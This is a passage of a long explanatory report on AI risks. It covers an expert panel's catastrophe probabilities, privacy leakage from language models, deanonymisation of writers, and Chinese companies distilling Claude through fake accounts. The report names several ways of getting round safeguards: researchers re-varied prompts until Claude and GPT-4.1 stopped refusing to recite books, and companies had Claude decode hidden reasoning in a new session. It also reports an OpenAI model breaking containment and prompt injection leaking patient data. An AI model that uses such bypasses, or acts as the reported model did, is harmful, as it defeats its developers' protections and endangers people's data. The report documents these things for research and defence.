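The severity scale partly explains why privacy does not rank higher. A leak of 500,000 patients' records from a hospital's AI system would be level 3 on the privacy scale, and a leak affecting 50 million people would be level 4. Only a total surveillance state or a worldwide loss of privacy would reach level 5. Leaks can therefore be common and costly, as O'Reilly's respondents believed, without ranking near the top of a list that depends partly on catastrophes.

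Attacks on AI systems may rank lower because of how the researchers divided the risks. Stealing a model's weights exploits a security vulnerability, but if someone then uses the stolen model to design a pathogen, an expert would probably count the deaths under weapons or dangerous capabilities. The security category can therefore exclude the worst consequences of an attack, even when better security would have prevented them.

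The experts who rated privacy were mostly different people from those who rated competitive dynamics, for example. A comparison of two risks therefore relies on ratings from two overlapping groups. Each group rated a subject its members know and may worry about more than other people do.

The panel separately rated how exposed 14 sectors are to each risk. It gave health care a median of 4 out of 5 for loss of privacy and rated finance as highly exposed to security vulnerabilities. Loss of privacy ranks lower for the world as a whole, but a hospital would be unwise to move it down its own list for that reason.

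### Why the experts' main concerns differ

The researchers also asked the panelists to choose up to three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. If everyone had used all three choices and spread them evenly, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the leading concern received only about twice an even share.

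Overreliance on AI shows the largest reported difference between the two lists, ranking 8th among the experts' concerns but 20th by expected severity. The researchers suggest that people may respond to prominent risks outside their own field, or that they care about harms the severity scale does not capture well. The first explanation is plausible because all 272 experts could choose overreliance as a concern, but only the 111 who claimed expertise in it rated its severity. The second is also plausible, because the category includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, which fit none of the scale's ten kinds of harm well. An expert could expect millions of people to become lonelier and still have no obvious reason to put points on level 4 or 5.

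The questions also differ. Someone who is almost certain that overreliance will do moderate harm may reasonably choose it over a disaster that will probably never happen. Expected severity should partly capture that, but people choosing three concerns do not have to calculate an average.

### What mitigation would change

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The probability of catastrophe dropped from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

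A larger fall does not necessarily mean that a defence would do more good. The researchers give three possible explanations for the larger falls. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, they may know that work is already under way, or those risks may have started higher. The study cannot separate these explanations.

Environmental harm and misalignment both started at about 17%, which makes their declines easier to compare. Environmental harm fell to 12% and misalignment to 9%. The panel may have thought misalignment was easier to reduce, but only 34 people rated environmental harm, so a few of them could account for the three-point difference.

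The researchers described mitigation in about a sentence to avoid anchoring experts on a particular budget or policy. One expert may have imagined better testing by developers and another an international treaty. The panel did not assess which measures would work, what they would cost, or how likely anyone is to take them.

Thompson's summary of the three top risks puts the chance of severe or catastrophic harm from each at 30% to 50%. That range probably covers the scenarios both with and without mitigation, because he gives a range of 7% to 22% for catastrophe alone from the same risks, and the 7% figure appears only in the scenario with mitigation.

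### How reliable are the probabilities?

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at one in five that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that might kill millions of people. In the study, a $100 billion loss or a global democratic collapse also counted as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. Experts used whichever kind of harm reached the highest level, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities refers to deaths.

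Putting $100 billion in losses on the same level as a million deaths equates each death with $100,000. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on harms that were easy to quantify. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after six people tested the questionnaire, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year. The change left losses between the two figures without a level. Thompson's later version closes the gap by extending level 4 to $100 billion, but the panel answered using the version with the gap.

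The financial threshold is also easier to reach if losses accumulate over five years. One expert on discrimination thought it would be hard to keep the annual cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion with pragmatic measures. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years without any single event that most people would call a catastrophe.

The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through a public form or professional networks. The researchers note that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than experts who ignore the invitation. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, but MIT says the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

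Averages from small groups can depend heavily on a few answers. With 34 raters, one person who moves from 0% to 100% shifts the average by almost three percentage points. Larger groups do not remove the problem if opinions are far apart. If eight of ten experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other two put it at 85%, the average is 21%, which none of them believes. The researchers found that experts disagreed most about these extreme outcomes, and three rounds of discussion did not resolve the disagreement.

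On misalignment, one expert expected that by 2030 AI models would complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and thought this would allow sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Others argued that AI systems have no goals of their own. There is no long record of comparable disasters to check either view against, whereas experts on cybercrime can at least start from past losses.

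A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The panel has no track record from which to judge its calibration. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people who have repeatedly made accurate predictions. The researchers chose specialists anyway because they thought generalists would lack the knowledge to distinguish 24 technical risks. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but it gives less support to the percentages.

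Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Even the top of that range is about 60 times lower than the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The researchers reply that one such tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths, compared with one million in their study, so its probabilities should be lower. They also say that the panel's estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, citing a question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The first reply is convincing, but nobody knows how much of the difference it explains. As for the second, an estimate within an order of magnitude could still be ten times too high, in which case the 21.5% should be about 2%.

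The 24 probabilities also cannot be combined into one, because a single disaster could belong to several categories. If an AI model that a company had rushed to release helped someone make a biological weapon, an expert could count the result under dangerous capabilities, weapons and competitive dynamics. Adding the probabilities would give more than 210%, since eighteen risks are at 10% or more and the other six are above 5%.

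For weapons and dangerous capabilities, the first two risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5% if every weapons catastrophe were also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe. It would be about 38% if the two were independent and 42.5% if they never happened together. The panel did not estimate how they are related, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against producing an overall figure.

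The study also has no baseline covering all sources of risk, so it cannot isolate the marginal risk that AI adds. After Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the results, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, not just AI. Grilo suggested that if they would hardly change, AI might merely have become associated with dangers that already existed.

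The estimates also predate the events of 2026. The last round ended in November 2025, eight months before Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The panel might now give higher figures for some risks, or lower ones if experts have become more confident in certain defences.

Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, told MIT Sloan that a 10% risk of catastrophe would be considered intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. The comparison treats the percentages as more precise than they are. The researchers describe 10% as a reference level, not an objective threshold, and say that small changes to the severity definitions could move some risks across it. Slattery told Burnham, more modestly, that the study identifies what experts think is worth attention now and does not predict that these things will happen. That claim does not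 require exact percentages, because even a 2% chance of a $100 billion loss from dangerous capabilities would have an expected cost of $2 billion.

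## How much private information can a model leak?

AI can expose a hospital patient's private information in three ways. A model trained on her record may have memorised it and reproduce it for a stranger. A model that never processed the record may identify her from posts she wrote under a pseudonym. Or a doctor may paste her notes into a chatbot whose operator leaves its database open to the internet. Memorisation has attracted a great deal of research, but misconfigured databases caused the cases below that affected the most people.

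### Why models memorise

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. One passage among billions changes the weights very little, but if it appears hundreds of times, each repetition pushes the weights further towards its exact wording. Larger models have more weights, so they have more room to store particular passages alongside general patterns. Nicholas Carlini and others reported both effects in 2023, from experiments on the GPT-Neo family of models.

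Some memorisation is useful. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that, under certain conditions, an algorithm that doesn't memorise cannot reach the best possible accuracy, because real data contain so many rare cases. If the training set for a model that reads X-rays includes only one image of a rare tumour, the model has to retain something specific to that image to recognise the next case. But a patient with a rare tumour is also easier to identify than one with pneumonia.

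Early experiments showed that outsiders could extract memorised text from models. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) recounts how Carlini and others planted out-of-place records, called canaries, in training data in 2019 and then recovered them from the model. In 2021 they recovered real training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023 Milad Nasr and others asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, and it eventually printed training text, including one verbatim run of just over 4,000 characters.

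### Extracting whole books

The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, which is long enough to make coincidence very unlikely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the probability of an exact match instead of checking a single attempt. If p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first correct token, p₂ to the second and so on, then

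probability of extraction = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A passage counted as memorised if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing it. To reach even that, the model must give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average, for fifty tokens in a row.

The team ran this test on 14 models whose weights anyone can download, moving through 200 books ten characters at a time. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely. The researchers got the model to generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from the first few words of its first chapter.

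Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, and their users have less control over how the model chooses its words. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked the model to continue it verbatim, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers varied the spelling, capitals and word order of the request at random until one version worked. They counted only nearly verbatim blocks of at least 100 words. These are the results for the same Harry Potter book:

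| Model | Versions of the request tried | Share of book recovered | Longest block | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 1 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model and reported the most successful run, so the table does not rank the models. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and the procedure failed, as it should. Ninety days after the researchers warned the developers, the procedure still worked on some of the models. The developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

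In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 extra training on novels (fine-tuning) and then tested them on 81 other books. By the researchers' measure, a fine-tuned model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes that figure. The measure counts any run of five words that also occurs in the book. A book of 300 excerpts, with 100 attempts at each, yields 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book itself, so a phrase like "two cups on the table" could easily turn up by chance. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the missing passages. Cooper, who worked on both book studies described above, accepts that the longest matches, of several hundred words, are genuine.

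The objection is convincing, particularly because the experiment had no control books that the models could not have memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains that extraction studies need such controls because ChatGPT will also reproduce text it never trained on if the prompt supplies enough of it. But a faulty measure does not show that the true figure is low, and Cooper thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal a lot of undiscovered memorisation.

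The internet contains many copies and quotations of Harry Potter, but a patient's referral letter might appear in the training data once, if at all. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) re-examines strings that earlier researchers had listed as memorised by a small model, Pythia-1B. The strings were predictable patterns or common internet text such as licences, books and code, and none contained sensitive personal information.

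The book experiments therefore show that models can store long passages and that safeguards do not reliably stop models from reproducing them. They are much weaker evidence that a model would reveal a private record. *Hubble* (2025) provides a more relevant test by inserting biographies and chats into its models' training data, so that researchers can measure the leakage of personal details directly.

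### Membership inference

An attacker can test whether a hospital trained its cancer model on a particular woman's record without extracting any text. This attack, called membership inference, relies on the fact that models tend to predict their training examples slightly better than other examples of the same kind.

In the strongest attacks, the attacker trains reference models, some with the woman's record and some without it, and compares the target model with them. The attacker measures each model's loss on the record, which is higher when the model predicts the record badly. Suppose the loss is usually around 2.0 for models that trained on the record and 2.6 for those that did not. If the hospital's model has a loss of 2.1, her record was probably in its training data. In practice the losses of the two groups overlap, often so much that the attacker can barely do better than guess.

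Training even one large language model is expensive, so few people had tried this attack on a large scale. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each main attack. They scored the attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack rates a random training example as more likely to be in the training set than a random example from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

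With typical training, in which the model processes each example once, the AUC never reached 0.7. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable, with an AUC of 0.699 at 85 million parameters and 0.553 at about a billion. Repetition had a clearer effect, as training a small model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

Some earlier papers had reported scores of around 0.8 with attacks that needed less compute, but many of their tests were flawed. The examples from outside the training data were often newer than the training data, so an attack could succeed by detecting the date of a text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, note that "blind" methods, which never query the model, can outperform published attacks on such tests. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026)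 points out that language itself also makes it less clear whether a text counts as part of the training data. A paraphrase of a patient's letter may contain all of her secrets without matching anything in the training data word for word.

These results are reassuring about general-purpose models that process most of their data once, but less so for a hospital that fine-tunes a model with many passes over a few thousand clinical notes. *LLM-CEG* (2026) describes a model that had almost completely memorised its training data, and membership inference against it reached an AUC of 0.876. Hospitals also cannot rely on an extraction test to rule out membership inference, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two.

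### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical except that one includes the patient's record and the other does not. Training involves some randomness, so the same data can produce different models. A training method M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every possible set of resulting models S,

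Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The same holds with D and D′ exchanged, so the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) states the guarantee in this form in its proof. A small ε means the model would have turned out much the same without her data.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the hospital used the patient's record. The odds are 1 to 1. Examining the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so the attacker's belief can rise no higher than e^ε / (1 + e^ε). For ε = 1, that is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%. An attacker who starts with less suspicion ends with less:

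| ε | Highest belief from a 50% start | Highest belief from a 1% start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 8, the formal privacy guarantee is nearly useless. But it limits what any possible attack could extract, and real attacks may extract far less. In the *LLM-CEG* experiments, ε = 8 protected as well as ε = 0.5 against the attacks tested. A developer who relies on that result assumes that nobody will invent a better attack.

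To train a model this way, developers limit how far any single example can change the weights and then add random noise to each update. The noise hides individual records, but it also obscures rare facts the model would otherwise have learned. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), which has a billion parameters, was the largest openly released language model trained entirely with differential privacy when it came out. Its ε is at most 2, and its δ, the probability allowed for cases the ε limit does not cover, is about one in ten billion. The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

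| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers report that VaultGemma performs as well as unprotected models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer training recipe, so privacy does not explain the whole gap between it and VaultGemma. The researchers found no memorisation when they tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training data, while every unprotected Gemma model showed some. Private training may not reduce performance when the unprotected model is poor. In the *LLM-CEG* experiments, it improved predictions on general text because the unprotected model had fitted its training data too closely.

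VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. Its developers included some documents up to seven times and treated each copy as separate. If a patient's letter appears twice, the effective ε doubles from 2 to 4, and an attacker who starts out 50% sure that the letter was in the training data could become up to 98% sure, instead of 88%. Someone whose details are spread over dozens of documents has very little protection.

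### Identifying people from what they write

Differential privacy cannot help a patient who has already described her illness on a public forum under a pseudonym. A determined investigator could always have identified her by comparing her posts with other sources, but this took hours, and few people were worth the effort until language models made it quick and easy.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no answer. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost between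 $1 and $4.

They also built a system that searches a fixed pool of accounts for the one belonging to a known person. With 1,000 candidates, it found 68% of the targets at 90% precision, and with 89,000 it found 55%. The researchers project about 45% for a million. A matching method that predates language models found almost nobody at that precision.

People who link their forum account to LinkedIn are not trying very hard to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that more careful users would be harder to find. Every Hacker News user in the test also had a findable LinkedIn profile. Precision could be lower if the test included people with no public profile, because the agent could only give a wrong answer or none for them. A smaller test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent identified 9 of 33 scientists, as far as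 the researchers could verify, and two of its other answers were probably wrong.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a newer experiment without web search. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, they gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Their largest test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2020. The reviews had never been public, and only a co-author who had helped run the conference handled them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. The team estimates that its experiments on naming people cost $2,709 for 18,677 texts, excluding some runs, or about 15 cents per text for all the models together.

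Fable 5.2 also identified the username behind 31% of Reddit comments. The figure was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2% for those with no earlier activity there. The model can only recognise people if its training data includes text by or about them. People can therefore lose their anonymity through training data even if the model never repeats a sentence of it.

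Fable 5.2 also gave a confidence level with its answers. Across the public texts in the study, answers with at least 25% confidence were right 87% of the time, and an attacker could use only those. The 13% that were wrong are also dangerous, because an employer hunting for a whistleblower might punish the wrong person.

Rewriting a text with AI makes its author somewhat harder to identify. It reduced another model's success rate at identifying authors from 41% to about 16% on a set of private reviews, and from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments. But well-known authors stayed recognisable. Of 34 stories by writers very familiar to the model, it named the author of 32 before rewriting and of 27 or 28 afterwards. Safeguards did little, since even the models that refused most often did so for under 2% of texts.

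Models can find facts about people as well as their names. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes a ChatGPT search that found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code. A pet's name can help an attacker get into an account, because websites often ask for it when someone has forgotten a password.

### Data that people hand over

Many AI services keep what their users type. In 2026 an independent researcher found that the app Chat & Ask AI, which passes users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had left its database open through a configuration mistake. Those three companies had no part in the mistake. The researcher could access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak*. The messages included full conversation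 histories, some about suicide.

Businesses can lose data in the same way. 302.ai, a Hong Kong service that gives customers access to many models through one account, left 17.6 million files in unprotected cloud storage. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that they included more than 144,000 chat logs, private documents and conversations from a company's customer support chatbot. Cybernews, whose researchers found the files, has no evidence that criminals copied them. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that the storage stayed open for about a month after the files were found in early August 2026.

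Private information can leak even when no one has broken or misconfigured anything. Tech Digest's *Private Anthropic Claude chatbot logs found online* (2026) reports that hundreds of Claude conversations, including résumés and internal security documents, appeared in search engines in July 2026. Users had created links to share the conversations without realising that search engines could index links posted elsewhere. Anthropic replied, accurately, that sharing a conversation makes it public, but people who share a link with a colleague probably do not expect strangers to find it through Google.

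Long retention makes each of these accidents worse. Mireshghallah and Li report that in September 2025 Anthropic extended storage of consumer chats from 30 days to five years for users who did not opt out of training on their chats. Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button could cause a conversation to be stored for up to ten years. Connected tools increase the amount of information that can leak, because an agent with access to email and patient files may send information to the wrong place by mistake or, after a prompt injection, on an attacker's instructions.

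### How serious is training-data leakage?

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have their priorities wrong. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% dealt with either memorised training data or cryptographic protection for chats. The remaining 8% covered leaks through agents, inference of private facts and the gathering of scattered personal details. These figures don't measure how much harm each problem causes, but they do suggest that some growing problems have received little study.

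The membership inference results and the lack of personal information among the strings from Pythia-1B support their view. Extraction also takes skill and patience, whereas anyone who found the Chat & Ask AI database could have read a stranger's messages. The practitioners who ranked data leaks first in O'Reilly's survey were concerned about what staff type into chatbots, and the incidents of 2026 suggest they were right to worry.

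Google's researchers say they trained VaultGemma privately because a model can memorise personal details before anyone tries to protect them, and later private fine-tuning does not erase them. They consider the danger greater for models with public weights, since an attacker can examine the weights directly for as long as they like. 302.ai could close its open database, but no one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The book experiments also show that developers can badly misjudge what their safeguards will block.

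For a general-purpose chatbot, ordinary data handling currently looks like a larger risk than leakage from the model, because the exposures are documented and involve millions of people. Leakage from the model becomes a greater concern when a developer trains repeatedly on a small set of sensitive records and then gives outsiders access to the model. A hospital that does this should test for both extraction and membership inference before release, and consider differential privacy even if it makes the model somewhat less accurate. A hospital whose staff only use another company's chatbot would gain more by controlling what they paste into it and how long the supplier keeps that data.

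## How are models stolen, and how much does it matter?

The company that supplies a hospital's chatbot also has to protect the model itself. In 2026, developers reported a huge amount of model extraction, in which outsiders train a copy of a model on its answers. There is far less public evidence of weight theft, but a thief who stole the weights would have the original model instead of an imitation.

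### How extraction works

Extraction relies on distillation, an ordinary technique in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, divide an attack into four stages: the attacker gathers queries, sends them to the teacher, trains a student on the answers and tests the result. If q₁ is the first query and y₁ the teacher's answer to it, B queries produce the training set

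D = {(q₁, y₁), (q₂, y₂), …, (q_B, y_B)}

In the simplest version, the student learns to predict each answer one token at a time, as it would any other text. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log P_θ(yᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Here yᵢ,ₜ is token t of answer i, and N is the total number of tokens in the answers. Each token adds a penalty, which is smaller when the student gives the teacher's token a higher probability. If that probability is 10%, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, and if it is 80%, the penalty is about 0.22.

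In the original 2015 form of distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token, which provide more information than the chosen token alone. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in the newsletter Interconnects that commercial services don't release the information this requires. Distillation now mostly means training on text that a stronger model wrote.

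A teacher model can also write practice problems or grade the student's attempts. The student's developer can use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces model extraction to Tramèr and others, who copied decision trees and other simple models through their public interfaces in 2016. In 2024 Carlini and others used carefully designed queries to recover some of the weights of commercial language models, so extraction and weight theft are not entirely separate.

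Copying a model successfully takes research skill as well as access, because more queries do not guarantee a better copy. Liu and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion weights to teach one with 8 billion, and compared four methods at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. As the number of queries rose, the simplest method's accuracy hardly changed, one method improved slightly and two got worse. Real campaigns use millions of queries, so these results may not carry over, but Lambert also reports that some teacher models unexpectedly make their students worse.

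### The disclosures of February 2026

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 12 February 2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. Gemini normally shows users a summary, and the full reasoning would be valuable training material. Google says it recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning. It attributed extraction attempts to companies and researchers around the world, and during 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

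OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives on the same day. According to a Reuters report in The News, it said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models and had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. In another part of the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said that Chinese developers had moved on from copying reasoning to longer processes that generate, clean and rank training data.

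The most detailed account, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly about coding and tool use, and Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had only about 150,000. Some of its prompts had Claude grade answers, and others asked it to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship.

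Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers with large networks of fake accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The prompts also looked innocent, and a typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that such queries look suspicious only when a provider examines many of them together.

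Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check the logs, but Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their systems.

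### What the answers cost

Suppose each exchange contained 1,000 tokens and Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens. The 16 million exchanges would have cost

16,000,000 × 1,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $240,000

Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for coding agents because they read and write long files. At the same price, the exchanges would cost between $2.4 million and $6 million. Even the higher figure is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model. But besides the answers, the copier still needs engineers, computers and a reasonably capable student model.

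Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He took the other two campaigns more seriously, because they could have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with the 20 billion that Olmo 3 used in a similar stage of training. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' progress.

### Later campaigns and the replies

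The campaigns grew after February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives these figures:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
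| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February figure. DeepSeek alone had about 80 times as many in two weeks as Anthropic had attributed to it in February, so Lambert's dismissal of its first campaign doesn't apply to this one. If the exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, they would cost roughly $28 million to $71 million in total at $15 per million tokens. The companies may have paid much less, since resellers often used stolen cards and login details.

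Moonshot and DeepSeek also found a way around one of Anthropic's protections, which had Claude return a coded reference to its reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. The companies saved the reference, opened a new session and induced Claude to turn it back into text. Anthropic has since made it harder for new accounts to alter the earlier parts of a conversation, a common step in attacks to extract Claude's reasoning.

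Some of the exchanges came from the companies' own customers. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic and presented Claude's answers as its Kimi model's. DeepSeek did something similar. The forwarded material included surveillance records of a person in Chengdu and working passwords for a Russian government database. These customers' data went to a company they had not chosen, although Google had said in February that extraction does not typically endanger ordinary users. A hospital that used such a service to draft letters could have exposed its patients' data in the same way.

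Blocking fake accounts would not stop all of this. Anthropic reports that another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which suggests MiniMax wanted the transcripts.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory the same month. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of making distillation the core of their development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. Some of the advisory's details are careless. For example,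 it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to contain Chinese developers. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's letter in February.

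At a private meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, but made no firm commitment. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, found that much of the practice is public. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

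### Defences against extraction

The American agencies recommend looking for accounts that work around the clock, reach their usage limits immediately or act in sync with other accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further measures, such as varying the style of answers or secretly switching an account suspected of copying to a weaker model. These measures can also affect honest customers. A hospital's scheduling agent may run all night too, and if the provider wrongly switches it to a weaker model, staff may not know why its work has become worse.

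Liu and colleagues tested ten defences, and none worked reliably against every attack. Detectors spotted a method that generated its own unusual follow-up questions, but they could barely distinguish ordinary-looking queries from normal traffic. Altering the answers weakened some of the copies trained on them and had little effect on others. The researchers also tried putting hidden statistical marks in the original model's text for copies to inherit, but the marks often failed to show up. Paraphrasing the answers could weaken one type of mark, though it also made the copy a poorer imitation.

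### Stealing the weights

Weight theft bypasses all these defences. The thief has to get access to the weights, copy them and take them out of the building or network.

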